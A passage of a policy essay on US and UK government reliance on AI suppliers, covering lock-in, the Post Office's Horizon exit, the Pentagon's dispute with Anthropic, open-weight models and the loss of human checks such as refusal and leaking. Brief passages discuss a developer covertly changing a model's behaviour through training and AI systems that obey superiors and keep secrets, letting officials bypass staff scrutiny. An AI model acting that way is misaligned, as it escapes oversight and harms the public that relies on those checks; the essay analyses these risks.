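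In Warner and Hefetz's statistical models, reversals were associated with contracts that saved too little money and with difficulty monitoring contractors and managing competition among them. Cities seemed to experiment with contracting out services with high transaction costs, where contracts are expensive to write and enforce, and some of these experiments failed. Cities that split a service between their own staff and a contractor were in a better position, because they kept up competition and could still provide the service if the contract failed. For example, a city whose own crews still collect rubbish in a few districts has drivers, a depot and a good idea of what a round should cost.

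A benefits agency could copy this by having officials decide some claims themselves. But the surveys cover services that people provided both before and after the change. A city that ends a rubbish contract can often hire the contractor's drivers, while an agency that ends an AI contract has no such workers to hire.

### The Post Office and Fujitsu

The UK Post Office shows how long a reversal can take even when the customer badly wants to leave. Its branches keep their accounts on Fujitsu's Horizon computer system. Faults in Horizon made it look as if money was missing from branches. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of the people who ran them, and courts convicted many based on Horizon's records. English law presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not.

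The Post Office's agreement with Fujitsu dates from July 1999. In 2021 the Post Office published changes to the agreement that were meant to make leaving easier. The Post Office would get access to some of Fujitsu's intellectual property, and Fujitsu would help transfer its responsibilities to a new supplier. The Post Office planned to move Horizon from Fujitsu's data centres to the cloud by the end of March 2023.

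The move ran into trouble, and in April 2023 the Post Office announced a one-year extension of the data centre services. According to The Stack, a technology news site, it then aimed to leave Fujitsu's infrastructure by March 2025, but it postponed that date too. A freedom of information response from the Post Office (2025) quotes its 2024 annual report, which gave March 2026 as the new end of Fujitsu's support contract and said work on a further extension was under way.

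Buying the replacement was also slow. Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time* (2026) reported on 30 June that the contract for new till software was still unsigned. OneView Commerce (2026) announced on 24 August that it had won the contract, 27 years after the Post Office signed with Fujitsu. The Post Office still had to install the software across its branches, which The Stack had counted at more than 11,600. The tills are also only part of the job. The Post Office has described Horizon as five systems in one, written in old versions of programming languages.

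Few customers have had a stronger reason to leave a supplier than the Post Office, which also had exit terms in its contract, but its exit was still delayed. Some of the delay may be due to poor management of the replacement programme rather than lock-in, and the contract notices do not show how much each contributed.

The product built around an AI model resembles Horizon more than the model itself does. Over ten years, an integrator could connect a claims system to hospital records, payments, appeals and fraud checks, and keep adding special rules. The agency might then find it easy to replace the model but very hard to replace the rest of the system.

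### How easily one model can replace another

For a simple task, such as summarising files, an agency may be able to switch models by changing a few lines of code, because the main suppliers' APIs work in similar ways. A new contractor would first have to hire and train people. An agency can also test several models on the same past claims before choosing one, which it could not easily do with contractors.

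Federal buyers seem to want this flexibility. Nextgov's *Agencies are prioritizing flexibility and cost savings in AI purchases* (2026) quotes an official at the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for other agencies, as saying that agencies value "choice, flexibility, and significant discounts" in AI. GSA also runs USAi, a platform where agencies can experiment with AI systems. GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* (2026) reports that fifteen agencies were piloting it and others were waiting to join.

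However, developers also retire old models, so an agency that is happy with its claims system may have to move to a new model on a date the developer chooses. A contractor's workforce usually changes more gradually, and experienced employees can train new ones.

### The Pentagon's attempt to drop Claude

In 2026 the US government tried to stop using Anthropic, a major AI supplier. The company wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that would bar Pentagon contractors from doing business with the company. The government also banned Anthropic's products from federal agencies and gave the agencies six months to phase them out.

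Goodwin and Salem think the six months suggest the government was responding to institutional pressure rather than a real security threat, since it would presumably have removed a dangerous product faster. But agencies might have needed that long whatever the government's motive. Palantir's platforms, which include Claude, were in use for operations involving Iran.

Finding every use of Claude would also have been difficult, because it runs inside other companies' products. Goodwin and Salem add that programmers use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to write other software, and nobody can reliably tell afterwards which code it wrote. A supplier might certify that it had not used Claude Code itself, but it could hardly check every component it got from someone else. Untraceable code is a problem if the government objects to anything Claude has ever produced, but less of a problem if it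 only wants to stop depending on Anthropic, because finished code keeps running without the company.

The Pentagon found other suppliers quickly. In early May it announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Signing a contract with a second company does not move any work to it, so GovWin IQ goes too far in saying that using several suppliers prevents lock-in. Microsoft and Amazon also offer Claude in their own products, so an agency that switched to either company could keep using Claude unless that company removed it.

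GovWin IQ reports that the administration was already reconsidering the ban in April, and that President Trump had said Anthropic was "shaping up". Agencies may have found Claude hard to replace, but many government leaders were also interested in Mythos, a newly announced Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding security flaws. The government's softer position is therefore weak evidence of lock-in.

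The courts have issued conflicting rulings. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

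The law firm reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A developer does have this ability, because it trains the model and can change how the next version behaves. Putting the model on an isolated network would stop the developer from altering it remotely, but would not undo the effects of training.

But the argument applies to every developer of a closed model, including some of those that signed agreements in May. It would justify testing each new version and keeping a second supplier ready. To single out Anthropic, the government would need a reason to think it was more likely than the others to misuse its influence. Anthropic's open request for limits is not obviously such a reason, because the Pentagon could read the terms and decline them, whereas a hidden change to a model's behaviour would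 be much harder to detect.

The dispute also tests a broader theory. In *Infrastructural Capture*, Späth and Molinero Junior (2025) describe a "privatization-dependency loop", in which outsourcing makes the government dependent on technology firms, which then use that dependence to influence the next round of outsourcing. They argue that earlier corporate giants, such as the oil companies, had political influence, but the government never needed them to run its own operations. Anthropic's product was part of those operations, but this did not protect the company from the designation, and rivals won the next agreements. The theory may describe the technology industry as a whole better than it describes any one firm, since the government replaced one AI company with others.

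Neither Goodwin and Salem nor GovWin IQ reports how long any agency took to replace Claude, or what stopped working when it did. The dispute therefore shows that the government can sign new suppliers within months, but not how quickly it can move the work to them. An agency's records could show this if they gave the date each use of Claude ended, what replaced it, and how the error rate changed.

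### How a new model can change decisions

Even a smooth switch can change who gets a benefit. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) compared how AI models read policy documents. To imitate an analyst who asks a chatbot what a bill is about, the researchers gave six commercial models the same instructions and a checklist of 31 items in five areas: national security, safety, civil rights, antitrust and industrial policy. The models scored each item from 0 to 100.

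The models usually agreed on a document's main subject but differed on the rest. For the AI section of a US defence bill, GPT-5.2 scored safety at 46, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 scored it at 43.75. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave national security only 38.75 and antitrust and civil rights zero. For the EU's Digital Markets Act, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 gave antitrust all 100 points, but Gemini gave industrial policy 2.5 and Grok gave it zero.

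The researchers' later article, *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* (2026), gives an example closer to an agency's work. They asked chatbots about a Biden-era rule on which countries could access the most powerful American AI. ChatGPT and Claude picked out its cybersecurity safeguards and audit requirements, while Grok treated it mainly as an export control. An agency that moved from Claude to Grok might stop noticing the safeguards in such documents, even though nobody had decided they were unimportant.

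The study does not establish which model was right. Its benchmark was another piece of software, which measured how similar a document's wording was to each item on the checklist. That software cannot distinguish a law that promotes something from one that restricts it, and it tends to give middling scores, so almost any model that gives a clear answer will look narrow by comparison. Carvão and colleagues accept that their benchmark is not necessarily better, and that different instructions might have produced different results.

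Their two accounts also describe Kimi differently. The paper groups it with GPT-5.2 and Claude as a model that spreads its scores widely, while the article groups it with Grok as one that often gives zeros. In a larger test on 883 documents, GPT-5.2 and Kimi identified similar numbers as mainly about antitrust, civil rights or industrial policy. They differed mostly over what counted as safety and as national security. None of the tests involved decisions about individual people, and developers have since released newer models.

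Replacing one model with another can change individual decisions even when accuracy stays the same. Suppose an agency's old and new models each decide 950 of 1,000 disability claims correctly. If they make the same 50 mistakes, the switch changes nobody's result. But if they share only 25 mistakes, the new model corrects 25 decisions and gets 25 others wrong, so 50 people get a different result.

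The agency could find these claims by running both models for a month before switching and having officials decide every claim on which the models disagreed. Each claim is either granted or refused, so when the models disagree, one of them must be wrong. Officials would therefore find a mistake in every file they opened, compared with one in 20 if they sampled the new model's decisions at random. They would miss the 25 mistakes that both models made, so they would still need a small random sample. The agency would also have to pay two suppliers for that month, and the old supplier would have to keep its model available.

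Carvão and colleagues point out that a model's behaviour can also change when the same supplier updates it. They recommend that agencies record which model and version they used, what instructions they gave it and how they checked the results.

### Free trials and what follows them

Suppliers have a reason to make the first contract cheap. In the earlier example, leaving would cost the agency $1.5 million, so the supplier could charge up to $500,000 a year more than its rival for three years. The extra $1.5 million would more than cover a free first year worth $1 million.

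A 2024 ProPublica investigation describes how Microsoft did something similar with security software. After a series of cyberattacks, President Biden asked technology companies in 2021 to help protect the government. Microsoft offered agencies up to a year's free use of the security features in its most expensive licence, the G5, which cost almost 60 percent more than the G3 licence many of them had. It also pledged $150 million in technical services and sent consultants to install the upgrades and train staff.

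The consultants seem to have mattered more than the free software. Microsoft had earlier offered a year's free use of another security tool, and fewer agencies accepted than it had hoped. Former salespeople told ProPublica that the consultants' help made the upgrades "sticky", because the new tools became part of employees' daily work. They said every Defense Department customer that accepted the G5 offer, including all the military branches, was paying for the G5 after its agreement came up for renewal in 2022 or 2023. Salespeople also advised agencies to drop rivals' products that the G5 made redundant, which left fewer alternatives for the next renewal.

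Some lawyers told ProPublica that the deals avoided the normal rules on competition and might have broken them. Microsoft replied that it had acted at the administration's request and followed the law, and that agencies were free to choose other suppliers but kept the upgrades because the products worked well. The Defense Department said it had tested several suppliers' products. Most of ProPublica's sources were former Microsoft employees, and the one it quotes most by name now works for a competitor. Agencies may have renewed because they were locked in or because the product was good.

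The government can also find it harder to reject a product on security grounds once many agencies use it. According to the Washington Examiner's *Biden officials who backed Microsoft software breached by China*, federal reviewers said they lacked confidence in assessing the overall security of a Microsoft cloud service for government. They authorised it anyway and noted in their summary that refusing would affect agencies already using it.

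AI companies have made agencies even cheaper offers. In August 2025 GSA announced that OpenAI would provide ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency for a year, and Anthropic soon matched the price. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley 2026) compares such deals with Microsoft's offer, which Dudley had investigated for ProPublica. The comparison is strongest where a supplier also connects its AI to an agency's files and daily work. An agency whose staff only type questions into a chatbot can switch to another fairly easily. The government itself is following the same pattern with USAi, which is free now, though GSA plans to charge for it from the 2027 financial year.

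Cheap introductory offers are not always bad for the buyer, because suppliers competing hard for the first contract may pass on much of their expected later earnings as early discounts. But the official who accepts a $1 licence gets the credit for saving money, while a successor has to negotiate the renewal. An agency could protect itself by agreeing the later prices before it accepts the discount.

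### What M-25-22 requires

The White House's main answer to lock-in is memorandum M-25-22, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). It applies to contracts that agencies put out to bid from about the end of September 2025, and to older contracts that they extend after that date. Its provisions cover several of the costs of changing supplier:

- Contracts must include terms against lock-in, such as knowledge transfer, portable data and models, rights to code and models that the supplier produces under the contract, and transparent prices.
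- Agencies must have a process for keeping the components they need to operate and monitor a system available for as long as necessary.
- OMB encourages agencies to make suppliers meet performance standards before they release a new version, or return to the old version if the new one falls short.
- When an agency decides not to extend a contract, it should work with the supplier on a plan for transferring data and anything built from it.

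Enforcing these terms could reduce what a supplier can charge at renewal. Knowledge transfer might also preserve the reason for the 21-day wait if the agency asks for explanations as well as settings. Portability lets an agency take its claims data and instructions to a new supplier, but the developer of a closed model is unlikely to hand over the model itself.

The memorandum is also in tension with the government's bargain prices. OMB suggests that agencies give credit to suppliers that avoid exclusive discounts and other incentives to concentrate spending on one company. A $1 licence is hard to refuse on those grounds, particularly when agencies have told GSA they want large discounts.

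M-25-22 does not cover the intelligence agencies or AI that is part of a national security system, so it would not govern Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks. It also excludes common commercial products with some AI inside them, such as a word processor that suggests text, and many staff may come to depend on AI through such products.

Good contract terms may not be enough, as the Post Office found. GAO lists obtaining data rights and increasing competition among the government's long-standing problems in buying technology. GSA has considered a standard clause on data rights and safeguards for AI contracts, but it postponed the clause once and did not include it in its notice for the June 2026 contract update, according to GovWin IQ.

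### Returning the work to people

OMB also advises agencies to decide in advance what would make them stop using an AI system, such as rising costs or worse performance. But the lock-in terms in M-25-22 are about moving to another supplier, and they do not require an agency to keep enough staff to do the work without AI.

Governments have stopped automated systems before. Australia ended Robodebt's income averaging in 2019, and the government later paused some of its powers to penalise welfare recipients. In both cases it could raise fewer debts or impose fewer penalties. A benefits agency cannot stop deciding disability claims, so if it withdraws an automated system, it has to find people to do the work.

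Suppose, as a rough illustration, that an agency receives 100,000 claims a year and an official can decide four a day, or 880 a year. Without AI, the agency needs about 114 officials. If AI decides four-fifths of the claims, it needs only 23, plus some reviewers. If the agency suddenly switched the system off, it would be 91 officials short. If it took a year to hire and train them, 80,000 claims would pile up, and clearing these over the following two years would take another 45 officials.

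The agency could avoid the backlog by keeping the system running while it recruited. This would be reasonable if it were leaving because of the price. If it were leaving because the system was wrongly refusing people, the refusals would continue for another year unless officials reviewed them. The calculation also assumes that the remaining 23 officials work as well as they used to, though their skills may have faded, and that they can train four times their own number while deciding claims themselves.

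The agency might not need to reverse the delegation completely. Officials could take back the decisions and still use AI to find documents or summarise long files, which would let them decide more than four claims a day. This would probably be more realistic than a return to the old office. The agency would still depend on a supplier, but for work that officials could check more easily.

No study described here has followed an agency that returned work to people after years of relying on AI. An agency could gather some evidence itself by switching the system off in one office for two weeks, with little notice to staff, and measuring how many claims they decided and how many they got wrong. It should run the first trial soon after adopting the system, while it can still compare the results with those of officials who used to decide every claim.

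## Agency-owned AI and the claim that AI can rebuild capacity

An agency can copy an open-weight model, unlike a contractor's workforce, and run it on its own computers for as long as it likes. Its copy will work as before even if the developer raises its prices or goes out of business.

Running an open-weight model is an odd form of insourcing, because the work moves back to the agency's computers but not to its staff. Ordinary contracting has no close parallel to this arrangement.

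### What the agency controls and what it lacks

An agency with its own copy of the model decides when to change it, and no supplier can retire it or swap in a cheaper one. After an appeal, the agency can rerun the old claim on the same version. Claimants' medical records stay on the agency's computers, and the agency can log everything the model writes, including the reasoning that most suppliers hide. Under M-25-22, agencies have to bargain for much of this in their contracts.

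The agency still cannot make the next model. Published parameters are the result of training and are not enough to repeat it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists 16 notable open releases, none of which came with the full data recipe. An agency can retrain a downloaded model on its own past claims, but that is a much smaller job than building a successor. It has to wait for a better model until a developer chooses to publish one.

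The agency also needs chips. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks Amazon's Ergo as the best American open-weight model. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which fill 1.1 terabytes of memory at one byte each. If a chip holds 192 gigabytes, the agency needs at least six to store a single copy, and more if many officials use it at once. Even developers run short of computing capacity. *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled its Kimi K3 model, because it couldn't keep up with demand. An agency could rent chips from a cloud company. It would then depend on a host again, but it could move the same model to another one.

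Specialist staff may be the hardest to get. Between the start of 2025 and April 2026, the US government posted only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise, according to Brookings. Many of its recently hired AI specialists were still on probation when the workforce cuts began, so agencies could dismiss them more easily than other staff.

### How far behind an open-weight model is

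Raschka measured how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each open-weight model, he found the first date on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score on an index of benchmark results. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. Ergo scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

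The lag is about three months for the best open-weight model and six for the best American one. But a downloaded model does not improve, so its lag grows by a day every day until the agency replaces it. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. An agency that took a year to approve it would begin using a model 429 days behind, or about 14 months. Slow approval could therefore put an agency further behind than choosing an open-weight model does.

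Other estimates of how far open models lag differ somewhat. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a benchmark they have seen, which might explain the difference. Using a model on an agency's own files is like a private benchmark, so the agency may find a larger gap than public benchmarks suggest.

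For many tasks, the lag behind closed models hardly matters. If Ergo can summarise a medical file accurately today, the release of a better closed model does not make its summary worse. An agency defending its networks against attackers who use the latest models has more reason to worry about the lag.

### The ban on DeepSeek

The leading open-weight model comes from China, which restricts who can use it. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove the products of DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, and barred them from buying more. *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the order rests on a 2018 supply chain security law and extends to other companies' products that use DeepSeek. *Washington bans DeepSeek from government agencies* (Gonzalez, 2026) describes it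 as covering all technology built with DeepSeek.

Kimi comes from a different company, but an agency that built its claims system on Kimi would still risk having to remove it after a similar order. Owning a copy of the model protects an agency from the developer's decisions, but the agency's own government could still order it to stop using the model.

How much security such a ban adds depends on how agencies would have used the model. Questions typed into a chatbot that DeepSeek hosts go to the company, but a copy running on an isolated network sends it no data. Even then, the developer's influence over training remains a concern, as in the Anthropic dispute, though the US government has more power over an American company than over DeepSeek.

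By Raschka's figures, avoiding Chinese models means a lag of 84 days in capability. That lag seems tolerable for most benefits work, but it depends on very few suppliers. Amazon released Ergo's weights only two days before he made the comparison.

### Tools that governments have built

Most governments that have built their own AI tools do not run their own models. The UK's Incubator for AI, a team of technologists inside the civil service, made a chatbot called Redbox for drafting and summarising. The official record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Redbox*, lists no external supplier. But *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears* reports that a freedom of information request showed the government-owned chatbot ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

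The incubator's own page, *Building better government*, reports that Redbox had more than 6,000 users, 150,000 chats and 1.3 million messages, an average of at most about 25 chats per user. The team retired it in 2025 because by then departments could buy Copilot and Gemini.

The Department for Business and Trade kept Redbox going. According to Dennen and Chernbumroong (2026), in *From Redbox to DBT Assist*, the department had been adapting the code for two years and now runs its own version. It has replaced the blank chat box with tools for particular jobs, such as checking a submission before it goes to a minister. The department could do this because the code was open and its staff already knew how to change it. The evidence that the tool works is thin. Dennen and Chernbumroong quote a policy adviser who found the checker "impressive", but give no measurements.

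The incubator has better evidence for Consult, which sorts the public's answers to government consultations into themes. Central government receives about 23 million answers a year, and analysing them by hand takes roughly 75,000 working days and £20 million. The team has tested Consult on 26 live consultations and estimates that it has saved over £500,000. It also reports that Consult consistently matched human performance in several evaluations. These figures come from the incubator itself, which built the tool. Consult also runs on a rented OpenAI model, so a price rise would reduce the savings.

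By May 2026 DSIT had closed several of the incubator's other tools, according to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026). They included Parlex, which searched parliamentary debates and had reached the prime minister's office only the previous November. The minister, Ian Murray, said more modern products had overtaken several of the tools. DSIT also paused its strategy on when government should build technology and when it should buy it.

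The US Air Force followed a similar path on a larger scale. Its research laboratory released a chatbot called NIPRGPT in June 2024. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* reports that the chatbot had 80,000 users within three months and 700,000 before it closed. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform for commercial models, and the Air Force gave NIPRGPT's users three weeks to move.

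DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31* reports that users would lose their chat history when the platform closed. Their uploaded files would not transfer automatically, and the Air Force had provided no tool for exporting them. A government can evidently lock in its own staff as thoroughly as a supplier can. The Air Force had always called NIPRGPT an experiment and had planned to close it in 2026. Even this "government" system was a set of commercial tools that contractors had helped to integrate.

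Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* reports that GenAI.mil now offers Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. Having three models should make it easier to leave any one of them. But BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* repeats a defence official's criticism that the platform is "a collection of stovepiped commercial products that you lock yourself into".

Switzerland has gone furthest towards public ownership. Mozilla reports that a Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. A government willing to pay for the training can therefore build a successor. It would probably have to accept a weaker model, since all the open-weight models Raschka names come from companies.

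### How much federal AI agencies build themselves

US agencies once built much of their own AI. *Government by Algorithm* (Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, 2020) found that agencies' own staff had developed 53 percent of the federal AI uses it identified.

The 2025 inventory suggests a lower in-house share. Contractors built or helped build about 63 percent of the systems in the roughly 1,600 entries that state who the developer was, and agencies built the other 37 percent alone. Among systems already in use, the in-house share was 28 percent.

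This is weak evidence of a decline. The 2020 researchers compiled their own list, while the inventory relies on agencies' reports, and most entries leave the question blank. The "in-house" label is also broad, because an American equivalent of Redbox could qualify while running entirely on rented models.

In the 2025 figures, in-house development and contracting were about equally common among projects that agencies had not yet deployed. Brookings suggests that agencies may be building more themselves than they used to, or that they may be able to make a prototype but need a contractor to put it into service. Redbox and NIPRGPT suggest a third possibility, that an agency builds a tool, proves that staff want it, and then buys a commercial replacement.

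### The case that AI could restore capacity

The hollow state literature warns that capable agencies lose capability when they hand over their work, but many agencies lost it long ago. An agency that already depends on consultants to write its contracts and has nobody to read their invoices may have little left to lose from AI and much to gain.

Pahlka (2024), a senior fellow at the Niskanen Center, makes a broader version of this case in an essay for *The Digitalist Papers*. She defines state capacity as a government's ability to achieve its policy goals, and blames its decline for failures ranging from the response to Covid to the slow construction of green infrastructure. She argues that AI will have to be part of the recovery, and that people overlook the danger of government falling further behind the private sector.

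She objects mainly to how governments try to manage AI's risks. Rules become stricter as they pass down a hierarchy, a process she calls the "cascade of rigidity". For example, a federal security law lets software teams choose from about 300 controls, but managers who lack the expertise to judge which ones matter insist on all of them. This can add months or years to a project and leaves less time for testing, so the software ends up less secure.

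Pahlka expected the same to happen with AI safeguards. She describes a health official who told researchers that certain programmes could not use "algorithms", which would have ruled out basic statistics. She therefore wants governments to put less effort into rules and more into hiring people who understand both the technology and the work. She blames the shortage of such people on earlier policies, including one that pushed agencies to outsource wherever possible.

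The examples are persuasive about how bureaucracies can behave, but later evidence on AI is more mixed. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order she criticised, though his administration kept many of its structures. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the high-impact systems in use in 2025 lacked some of the required information about how agencies were managing their risks. The requirements did not stop agencies from deploying these systems with incomplete paperwork. Some agencies may have had good safeguards that they failed to report.

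Pahlka argues that an agency needs competence to use AI well, so she does not present AI as a substitute for it. This is a problem for the hope that AI can rebuild hollow agencies, because the agencies with the most to gain are also the least able to choose a system, test it or notice when it fails.

Waiting for the staff to return can also harm people. In *AI in Government*, a 2025 essay on Schneier on Security, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier put the number of Americans who die each year while waiting for a decision on disability benefits at 30,000. They argue that AI could shorten the wait by doing a first review of the documents. Without an AI system, a claimant in that queue may realistically get no decision at all, so it would be wrong to compare the system only with an experienced official who has time to read everything.

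But Sanders and Schneier were describing what a different administration might have done. They write that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had saved little and produced few successful examples of automation.

AI might also help agencies understand old software. A model that explained the code in a system like the Post Office's Horizon could give a customer knowledge that only its supplier now has. The nearest measured result comes from a UK trial of AI coding assistants with more than 1,250 licences, reported in DSIT's *Government coders using AI to each save 28 days a year*. The department's guidance told developers to understand AI-written code as thoroughly as if they had written it. If they do, the saved time is a real gain in capacity. But the 28-day figure doesn't measure understanding, and a developer who skipped that step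 would save even more time.

### Using AI to oversee contractors

AI could most directly reverse the hollowing out by helping agencies check their contractors. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 invoices a year, of which 200 contain overcharges, and its auditors have time to check 500. If they choose at random, they will find about 10 of the overcharges. Suppose an AI system then compares every invoice with the rates in the contract and flags 400, including 160 of the overcharges. The auditors can check all 400 and still have time for 100 that the system did not flag. They find at least 160 overcharges with no extra staff.

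These numbers are invented, but the gain is plausible because the auditors already knew what an overcharge looked like and were only short of time. The system would help less with an invoice that billed 300 hours of consulting at the correct rate for work that needed only 100, because somebody would have to know how long the work should take.

The UK is trying something similar with its largest projects, which account for over £805 billion of spending. Reviewers have to read hundreds of documents about each project. The incubator's Scout tool summarises these documents and flags possible risks, but expert reviewers still make the assessment. Scout is in testing, and the incubator's page gives no results yet.

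A review of contracts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) shows what can happen without that expertise. In 2025 a DOGE software engineer, Sahil Lavingia, wrote a program that used AI to decide which contracts were "munchable", meaning that the department could cancel them. He had no background in health care or government, according to a ProPublica investigation that June. The program gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract. It listed roughly 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000.

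The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica identified at least two dozen that the VA had since cancelled, including one for maintaining a gene sequencing device used in cancer research. Lavingia accepted that the program had made mistakes and said he would never recommend that anyone simply follow its results. The VA said its staff reviewed contracts before cancelling them, so the program did not necessarily cause the cancellations.

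A current model could read each contract in full and would probably get the values right, but another fault would be harder to fix. Lavingia told the model to mark services that the VA's own employees could easily take over. Whether they could depends on which employees the VA has, what they know and how busy they are. None of that is in the contract, though an official who ran the hospital laboratory might have known it. The program was meant to reduce reliance on contractors, but it left out the in-house judgment the VA needed to decide which ones it could do without.

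### Telling recovery from deeper dependence

An agency's output doesn't show whether it is rebuilding capacity, because it can decide more claims each month while its staff become less able to decide claims themselves. Staff opinion doesn't show this either. In a UK government evaluation of Microsoft 365 Copilot, 82 percent of users said they would not want to go back to working without it, but people would say that whether the tool had made them better at their jobs or they could no longer manage without it.

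| Measure | If the agency is recovering | If it is becoming more dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Claims decided each month | Rises | Rises |
| Staff satisfaction with the system | High | High |
| Accuracy of staff on claims decided without AI | Holds steady or rises | Falls |
| Share of planted errors that staff catch | Holds steady or rises | Falls |
| Changes to the system that staff can make themselves | More | Fewer |
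| Spending on consultants to specify and check work | Falls | Rises |

The third measure is probably the most useful, but an agency could misread it by looking at the gap between performance with and without AI. Suppose two offices both improve from 90 to 95 percent accuracy with AI. Without AI, the first office's accuracy rises from 80 to 82 percent, while the second's falls from 80 to 65. The gap widens from 10 points to 13 in the first office and to 30 in the second, but only the second is losing skill. The agency should track the score without AI, starting before it installs the system.

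An agency also needs to compare the AI system with a realistic alternative. Long Beach, California, did this with a chatbot called Elby. Government Technology reports that the city paused the rollout because the chatbot did not noticeably improve on an ordinary search bar. The city still had people who could judge whether the chatbot worked.

Other changes could affect these scores. If an agency hires ten experienced officials in the same year that it buys an AI system, its staff will score better on tests taken without AI, whatever the system does to their skills. The agency could separate the two effects by introducing the system in half its offices, chosen at random, and in the rest a year later. The test claims would have to be new to staff in both groups, and officials from outside those offices would have to agree on the right answers first. An agency with nobody left to do that would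 need to borrow officials from another agency to find out whether AI was helping it recover.

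## What changes when no people do the work

When a government contracts out public work, people still do it, but for a different employer. A therapist still treated the patient at the end of Arizona's chain of mental health contracts. If she had learned that the state was breaking the law, she could have refused to take part, told a journalist or testified in court. An AI system in her place might do none of these things, even if the agency ran it on its own computers.

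### Five ways that staff have checked governments

Staff can refuse orders. In September 1972 President Nixon's White House counsel, John Dean, gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the US tax service, a list of hundreds of people connected to the rival presidential campaign and asked him to investigate them. Walters took the list to the treasury secretary, who told him to do nothing. Walters locked it in a safe and later gave it to a congressional committee.

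Human workers can leak information about what the government is doing. Edward Snowden was working for a contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, when he gave journalists documents in 2013 showing that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the law did not authorise the programme, and Congress voted to end it. Goodwin and Salem point out that a civil servant's disclosure about military aid to Ukraine led to impeachment proceedings in President Trump's first term.

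People who do the work can testify about it. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu employee, told an English court in 2019 that the company's staff could change Post Office branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had long denied. The court's judgment helped branch managers overturn their convictions.

People who do the government's work can strike. In March 1920 rebel troops seized Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Millions of Germans stopped work, ministry officials refused to carry out Kapp's orders, and he gave up within days. American law forbids federal employees to strike but generally lets contractors' employees do so, so contracting out has added a check in this respect.

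Public workers can also vote. After Ohio passed a law in 2011 limiting their bargaining rights, their unions forced a referendum, and more than 60 percent of voters rejected the law.

People who lose government jobs to automation can still vote. Strikes would mostly disappear, since few people would be left whose absence could stop the work. Logs might replace some testimony and preserve details that people would forget, but only if the agency keeps the logs and has to hand them over.

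Whether refusals and leaks disappear depends on how developers build AI systems. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (2026), O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter expect the government to get systems that obey their superiors and protect secrets unless the law requires otherwise. They warn that officials might then give their most controversial work to AI.

Some of this power moves to the supplier's staff. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google did not renew the contract. But these employees had heard about the project, whereas an engineer at a model developer would not normally see which disability claims an agency was refusing.

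### The harm that officials' discretion can do

Officials have also misused their freedom. Louisiana let voter registrars turn away anyone who could not explain a passage of the constitution to their satisfaction, and the registrars used this power to keep Black citizens from voting. The Supreme Court struck down the test in Louisiana v. United States (1965). In Illinois in the 1990s, state employees took bribes to give truck licences to unqualified drivers. In 2015, after the Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples could marry, Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, followed her conscience and refused a lawful order to issue marriage licences.

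People may also fail to refuse when it matters most. O'Keefe and colleagues list the My Lai massacre among the scandals that came to light because somebody spoke up. But American soldiers had already killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers, and only a few of those present tried to stop the killing.

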